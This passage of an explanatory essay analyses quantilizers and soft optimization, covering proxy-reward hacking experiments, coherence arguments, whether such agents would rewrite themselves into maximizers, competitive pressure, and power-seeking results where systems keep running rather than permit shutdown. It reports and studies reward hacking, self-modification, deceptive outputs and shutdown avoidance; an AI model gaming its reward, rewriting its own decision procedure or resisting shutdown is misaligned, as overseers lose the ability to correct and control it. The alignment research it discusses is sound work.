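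The softer agents did better in every row, but the column shows the best result among several kinds and strengths of penalty, which the experimenters could pick because they had the true reward. Some penalties helped very little. For diabetes, penalizing unusual individual actions gave −73.4 thousand at best, slightly worse than the base policy. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time is never far from the base policy in any one decision, but the patient's glucose level gradually leaves the healthy range. Taylor found the same difficulty with quantilizers that limit each decision separately. Penalizing departures from the base policy in both the agent's actions and the situations it reaches gave −47.6 thousand.

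The researchers did not train the language model on its "true" reward because they had found that this reward could also be hacked with enough optimization. The larger reward model measures V better than the small one does under the conditions of the experiment, but it would no longer measure V well if an agent optimized it directly.

### Earlier experiments

Researchers ran experiments that measured both proxy and true value before language models became the usual subject, and two of these studies tested quantilizers. One was Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on corrupted reward channels, which used a grid world where one square displayed a falsely high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learners tended to settle on that square, while quantilizing agents collected more true reward.

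In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using records of human play as the base distribution. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the records with the highest proxy scores.

| Game | Proxy | True reward | What the maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | How far a simulated robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
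| Video Pinball | The game's score | The score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The agents trained to maximize the proxy had low true reward in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them. Imitating all the records was much harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q did not do substantially better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

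Video Pinball was the only one of the three in which Carey's theorems gave quantilizers a guarantee, so in theory they should have done best there. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, which the trained ones only approximate from a sample of games. Lack of data may also have mattered, since the top 1% contains only about four of the 380 records for Video Pinball, compared with about 38 of the 3,835 for Hopper. When imitation does better than the quantilizer, using the proxy has not improved the choice, even if the quantilizer easily beats the maximizer.

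In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a true score declines as a system optimizes a learned proxy harder. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained the proxies on its preferences. Khalaf and colleagues and *Correlated Proxies* both used versions of this design. It makes computing the true score practical for millions of answers, which would be impossible with human raters, but both scores omit anything people value that the fixed reward model misses.

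In about four fifths of the 2023 reinforcement learning experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell, however hard the agent optimized the proxy. In those cases, choosing a softer agent would have lowered the proxy score without raising the true reward.

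## How alignment arguments shift between the senses

A quantilizer that might draw an option below the top has a lower expected proxy score than the maximizer. Discussions of AI alignment sometimes conclude from this that an agent that does not maximize pursues a dominated strategy, that it would rewrite itself as a maximizer, or that maximizers will outcompete it. Defenders of the quantilizer can make a similar leap, from the claim that nothing dominates it on true value to the claim that it is better or safe. Each of these conclusions needs a further premise.

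The original objection is correct if U is all that an agent cares about, as with the practice manager who wants only the bonus. Such an agent loses by its own standard when it randomizes. That description fits a quantilizer less well, because its behavior also depends on q and the base distribution. Its designers chose these because they did not want the system to treat U as the whole goal.

### From a lower score to a dominated strategy

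The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a widely cited case against dominated strategies in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls a strategy dominated if "there exists some other strategy that does strictly better". His examples are about people with inconsistent preferences.

A person prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They start with a slice of mushroom, pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the same slice and one penny less, so the series of swaps is a money pump.

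In another example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, no matter how she values apples relative to oranges.

The last example concerns the independence axiom. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a person gets to play, and a switch, initially set to the sure million, can change the prize to the 90% gamble. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If they get to play, they pay another penny to set it back. However the coin lands, they end up with less money than if they had left the switch alone.

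In all three cases the agent loses something it wants and gains nothing in exchange. According to a footnote, the pizza argument assumes that the agent prefers more money to less. The quantilizer argument similarly assumes that the agent prefers more proxy points to fewer, whatever else changes, which is true if U is its only goal. For designers who suspect that a10 is harmful, its 4 extra points over a6 differ from the money in the pizza example, because getting them may mean losing something the designers value more.

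A quantilizer can still waste things that matter on any view. Suppose a practice currently plans to adopt a10 and can change its mind twice before the plan takes effect, for a fee of 0.01 points each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that draws afresh on both occasions pays 1.6 fees on average, and has a 16% chance of leaving a10 and then returning to it, having paid two fees for no change. A rule that keeps a10 on the first occasion and draws only on the second adopts each plan just as often as the quantilizer does, but pays only 0.8 fees on average. It therefore does better under every candidate objective that counts only the final plan and the fees. The critic is right about this case whatever the true value is, but the practice can fix the problem by drawing once instead of maximizing.

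Yudkowsky's broader conclusion is that if an agent avoids dominated strategies, we can view it as maximizing expected utility. Other writers add that advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies and therefore behave like expected utility maximizers. Yudkowsky's essay does not offer a proof, and another footnote describes its examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

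Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, discusses this wider argument and cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who denies that there are any coherence theorems of the required kind. The results that people usually cite do fall short of the conclusion:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not mention dominated strategies. Savage's theorem has the same form.
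- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses. They show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. But they constrain beliefs, not preferences.
- Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated choices, but it takes for granted that the agent can compare all outcomes and that its preferences are transitive.

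Completeness, the axiom in dispute, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A medical practice might be unable to rank a plan that suits commuters against one that suits housebound patients. If it were indifferent, any small improvement to the commuter plan would make it prefer that plan. If it still cannot rank them after a small improvement, it has a gap in its preferences.

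Someone might try to exploit this gap by getting the practice to swap the commuter plan for the housebound plan, then swap that for a slightly more expensive version of the commuter plan. The practice has no preference against either swap, yet it ends up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. This policy never goes against its preferences, since it does not prefer the expensive commuter plan to the housebound one. A practice that knows which trades are coming can therefore have incomplete preferences without losing anything.

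Narrower theorems show that if an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, its preferences must be transitive. But having a price for every swap already assumes completeness, and transitivity alone does not make an agent an expected utility maximizer.

Bales is more sympathetic to the argument for completeness, at least when the aim is to model an AI system's behavior, but still rejects the wider argument for three reasons.

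First, nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates the continuity axiom. The closest attempt shows that some of these agents will pay a penny to avoid any chance of a bad outcome, however small, which may be unwise but is not a sure loss.

Second, advanced systems may not avoid every possible exploitation. A weakness does no harm if no one is both able and willing to exploit it, and removing it takes computing power and development effort that might be more useful elsewhere.

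Finally, the conclusion is uninformative, because every pattern of behavior maximizes some utility function. A person who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back may want different things at different times. Similarly, a quantilizer that draws a7 maximizes a function that gives 1 to taking a7 on this occasion and 0 to everything else. We already knew that it does not maximize U.

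Yudkowsky names Wald's theorem as the real argument for expected utility. Under this theorem, the q = 0.5 quantilizer is undominated when choices are compared across the eleven candidate objectives, but only a10 is undominated when they are compared on U alone, with each plan's score certain. The theorem takes the points of comparison as given, so it cannot settle whether the quantilizer should be judged by U or by the candidates.

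One can also accept that the quantilizer is incoherent but deny that this is a fault. An agent may follow a proxy only where the proxy is reliable, such as among plans that people ordinarily choose. Its decisions are then incoherent in the usual sense, because coherence requires maximizing expected utility without such a limit. No utility function that a theorem could derive from coherent choices would be the proxy this agent uses. On this view, a proxy for an unknown utility function can be good even if the agent should not maximize it.

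If designers can identify the unreliable options, they can remove them and maximize over the rest without departing from coherence.

### From a lower score to self-modification

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove its randomization. *infrafunctions and robust optimization* calls this the standard objection to designs that randomize. An agent that sometimes takes actions that are suboptimal by its utility function has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops.

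Armstrong made a similar argument about satisficers in his 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximizer of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So becoming a maximizer doesn't lower the expected value of U, unless others penalize the agent for being one. A satisficer looking for a way to reach its threshold can therefore turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the details. If rewriting itself is easy and the task is complicated, this may be the simplest solution. Armstrong concludes that, without very careful safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous.

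A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse it and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

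Another reader objected that Armstrong had given the satisficer a maximizer's utility function and then placed the threshold outside it. If the function stops rising at 9, the agent has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer, and if the function falls when there are too many paperclips, it has a reason not to. Armstrong replied that such an agent already maximizes a different function, and that the dispute was about words. But the objection matters because the inequality compares the two agents by U, so it gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself only if the agent judges the rewrite by U.

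For a satisficer, this judgment depends on whether the rewrite clears the threshold. A quantilizer also considers how likely people would be to do the same thing. MIRI draws this contrast in its announcement of Taylor's paper, saying that maximizing may be an effective way to satisfice but not an effective way to quantilize. *Mild optimization*, a page on the website Arbital, explains the difference in terms of stability. A satisficer approves of its own way of deciding but may approve of others too, so nothing keeps it a satisficer. A quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer".

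Suppose the ten plans come with an eleventh option, which is to install a maximizer and let it choose. The maximizer would choose a10, so this option also scores 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 6 could then install the maximizer every time without breaking its rule. If people would install a maximizer in one decision out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would do so in at most one out of 5,000.

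This protection depends entirely on the base distribution. The quantilizer does not rule out the eleventh option, which has the top score. If the base distribution comes from software engineers who would install a maximizer 20% of the time, the quantilizer will install one 40% of the time. Taylor's guarantee still holds if the designers are right that k is 1.2, because an option with a base probability of 20% can then have a cost of at most 6. But if installing a maximizer is catastrophic, its cost exceeds 6 and the designers are wrong about k.

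A single rewrite may also be permanent. If people install a maximizer once in 10,000 decisions, they have a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once over 1,000 decisions, and the quantilizer's chance is up to 18%. The cap still limits the increase to a factor of two, but 18% is a high chance of ending up with the agent the designers were trying to avoid.

The rewrite also doesn't have to look like a rewrite. *Mild optimization* notes that a system has many places where taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. The system might also build a second system to do the difficult part, as a person might to save effort. Designers would have to ensure that the base distribution gives little probability to any of these actions.

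The designers would judge the rewrite by V. If they chose the quantilizer for its worst-case guarantee, they would see the rewrite as a loss, because it lowers the guarantee from 5.6 to −2. An agent that used the same standard would have no incentive to become a maximizer. A commenter on *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* goes further and asserts that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, meaning they would not want to change how they decide.

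An agent that judges by the worst case will want to redraw its plan whenever it reconsiders, because any plan it draws has a worse guarantee than a fresh draw. To avoid redrawing repeatedly, it has to commit to the first draw. So it is stable against becoming a maximizer, but it still has a reason to change its own procedure.

Bales gives an example of a rewrite that makes an agent more coherent but is bad by the agent's own standards. An AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is designing a successor. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C. The successor's greater coherence is no advantage to the original system if the successor wants something else. Similarly, a maximizer's higher score on U gives a quantilizer a reason to become a maximizer only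 if the quantilizer would already set aside the base distribution to gain more U.

### From a lower score to losing the competition

Even if a quantilizer never rewrites itself, people might replace it. A company whose system scores higher could win customers, or developers could keep only the higher-scoring version of a system. Objections about self-modification do not apply to this argument because it does not depend on the quantilizer's goals. Its conclusion does depend on the criteria people use to choose between systems.

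Suppose two companies sell systems that choose among the ten plans, one a maximizer and the other a quantilizer with q = 0.5. Each month, each company's customer base is multiplied by its system's proxy score, and both are then scaled down by the same factor to keep the total constant. The maximizer scores 10 and the quantilizer 8, so the ratio of the maximizer's customers to the quantilizer's grows by a factor of 1.25 every month. If the companies start with equal numbers of customers, the maximizer has about 90% of them after ten months.

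This calculation doesn't use true value. In the earlier case where U overrates only a10, by 5, the maximizer's true value is 5 and the quantilizer's is 7. The maximizer still takes 90% of the market if customers respond to U. If they respond to V, the quantilizer has about 97% of the customers after ten months. If they respond to the average of U and V, both systems score 7.5 and neither gains market share.

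The outcome therefore depends on how soon and how clearly customers notice the difference between the score and what they wanted. A patient who cannot book a check-up may change practices, but a government that pays practices by the 48-hour figure will reward those that report the best figure. In that case maximizers may well win, as predicted, and become more common, but that would be no reason to think that patients are better off with them.

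Bales describes three ways development pushes AI systems towards competence. People work to improve them, developers and markets keep the more capable ones, and AI systems may help to build better ones. Bales accepts that these pressures make systems less exploitable, but doubts that they remove all exploitable behavior.

Competition has not eliminated incoherent preferences elsewhere. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards in competitive markets have kept majority voting, presumably because the cycles do little harm or voting has other advantages. Democracies survive even though governments reverse each other's policies after elections. Bales also cites evidence that many nonhuman animals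 come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater coherence.

Quantilizers may be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their proxy scores. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a quantilizer that draws many outputs from a generative model, such as a language model, and returns one of the best. Selecting the best thousandth of outputs takes about 1,000 draws but provides only about 10 bits of optimization, where each bit halves the fraction of acceptable outputs. According to the post, this is probably uncompetitive with building a larger model and training it for longer.

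This objection is mostly about the compute used for searching, which best-of-n also requires. Randomizing requires generating more answers than best-of-n for the same cap. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the search. It is less clear how to train a quantilizer in the first place. In a 2026 exchange with readers of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called this an open problem.

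If quantilizers do lose in the market, a company that adopts one loses customers. Whether the benefit to users outweighs that loss is again a question about V.

### From undominated to safe

Defenders of the quantilizer can also conclude too much from the fact that no choice dominates it. The maximizer can be undominated too, so preferring the quantilizer requires a way to compare undominated choices, such as a worst-case guarantee with a known k, a prior, or measurements of true value.

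Anyone who argues for quantilizing also has to say what it is better than. The title of Taylor's paper calls quantilizers "a safer alternative to maximizers", which compares them with one other rule. Plain imitation was hard to beat in Carey's experiments, and so was a smaller n in those of Gui and colleagues. Risk aversion is another option. The proposal in the Forethought exchange is to train AI systems with diminishing marginal utility, so that each further gain adds less utility. Such a system is cautious about gambles but still maximizes expected utility, so by the linearity proof it has no reason to randomize.

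An option can be better than another without being safe. The quantilizer's cap limits harm only to a multiple of the harm from ordinary behavior, so it is reassuring if ordinary behavior almost never causes serious harm, but not if it often does. MIRI did not present quantilization as a complete solution, writing that it "is not a magic bullet".

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that any power a quantilizer has beyond that of its base distribution brings extra danger. Its example is a language model asked to write as a good and capable person solving a scientific problem. With one draw, the answer is about as safe as such a person's would be. With many draws, the chosen answer might imitate a more brilliant biologist than any now alive, whose inventions could have unintended consequences. It might even imitate a deceptive AI system pretending to be a good biologist.

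The second danger is that a learned model only approximates human behavior, so it may give some probability to outputs no human would produce. If one output in 10,000 is deceptive and also scores very well, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could return a deceptive output 10% of the time. The cap of 1/q still holds, but it applies to the learned distribution, not to the human behavior the designers trust.

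A commenter on the same post defends quantilizers as safer than systems that do not imitate people at all, provided that the training data are safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter is more concerned that the training data may not be safe. Another commenter warns that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost has no upper limit, and the post's writer doubts that useful limits exist. Taylor's proof needs a limit only on the average cost, but designers may find even that hard to verify.

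*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives another reason not to assume that soft optimization is safe. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its goal readily redirects its choices. For most goals, such rules tend to favor options that keep more outcomes available. The paper's results cover maximizers and also quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

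Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one, the system lets people switch it off, and the other nine require it to keep running. If we give the outcomes the scores 1 to 10 in every possible order, a maximizer keeps running in 90% of the orders. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a uniform base distribution keeps running at least 80% of the time in every order, and 90% of the time averaged over the orders. So on average, randomizing does not make the system more likely to allow shutdown.

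If people would accept being switched off half the time and otherwise choose evenly among the remaining nine outcomes, the same quantilizer accepts it 50% of the time on average, while the maximizer still accepts it only 10% of the time. The quantilizer's caution comes from its base distribution, so a quantilizer with a poor base distribution lacks that caution.

The same holds for a quantilizer that draws computer programs at random instead of human actions. With q at one in a million, a list of a few million random programs will almost certainly include one from the top millionth, which is the slice the quantilizer samples from. A perfect optimizer that could output only a position on that list, a message of a little over 20 bits, would do at least as well. If a short message from a powerful optimizer could be dangerous, this quantilizer is equally worrying.

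Even with a good base distribution, caution can exclude outcomes the designers want. *Mild optimization* points out that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the way things are now. The page also suggests combining mild optimization with other safeguards, such as limits on a system's side effects, because a solution found with little effort could still do great damage.

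### The four inferences compared

| Inference | Measure | Options compared | Judge | What would make it valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on the proxy, so it pursues a dominated strategy | Proxy score, or amounts of things the agent wants | The quantilizer's choices and another available strategy | The agent itself | U is all the agent cares about, or the loss counts under every candidate objective, as a wasted fee does |
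| Worse on the proxy, so it would rewrite itself as a maximizer | Proxy score for a maximizer, proxy rank and base probability for a quantilizer | Keeping the present rule and handing the decision to a maximizer | The agent's present decision rule | The agent judges the rewrite by expected U alone, or the base distribution makes rewriting common |
| Worse on the proxy, so it will be outcompeted | Whatever the selection rewards | Rival systems | Customers, developers or a training process | Selection follows the proxy score closely enough to outweigh differences in true value |
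| Undominated on true value, so it is better or safe | True value | The quantilizer and every other rule the designers could use, including imitation | The designers | For "better", a sound limit on average cost, a trusted prior or measured true value that favors it over the alternatives; for "safe", also a worst case the designers can accept |
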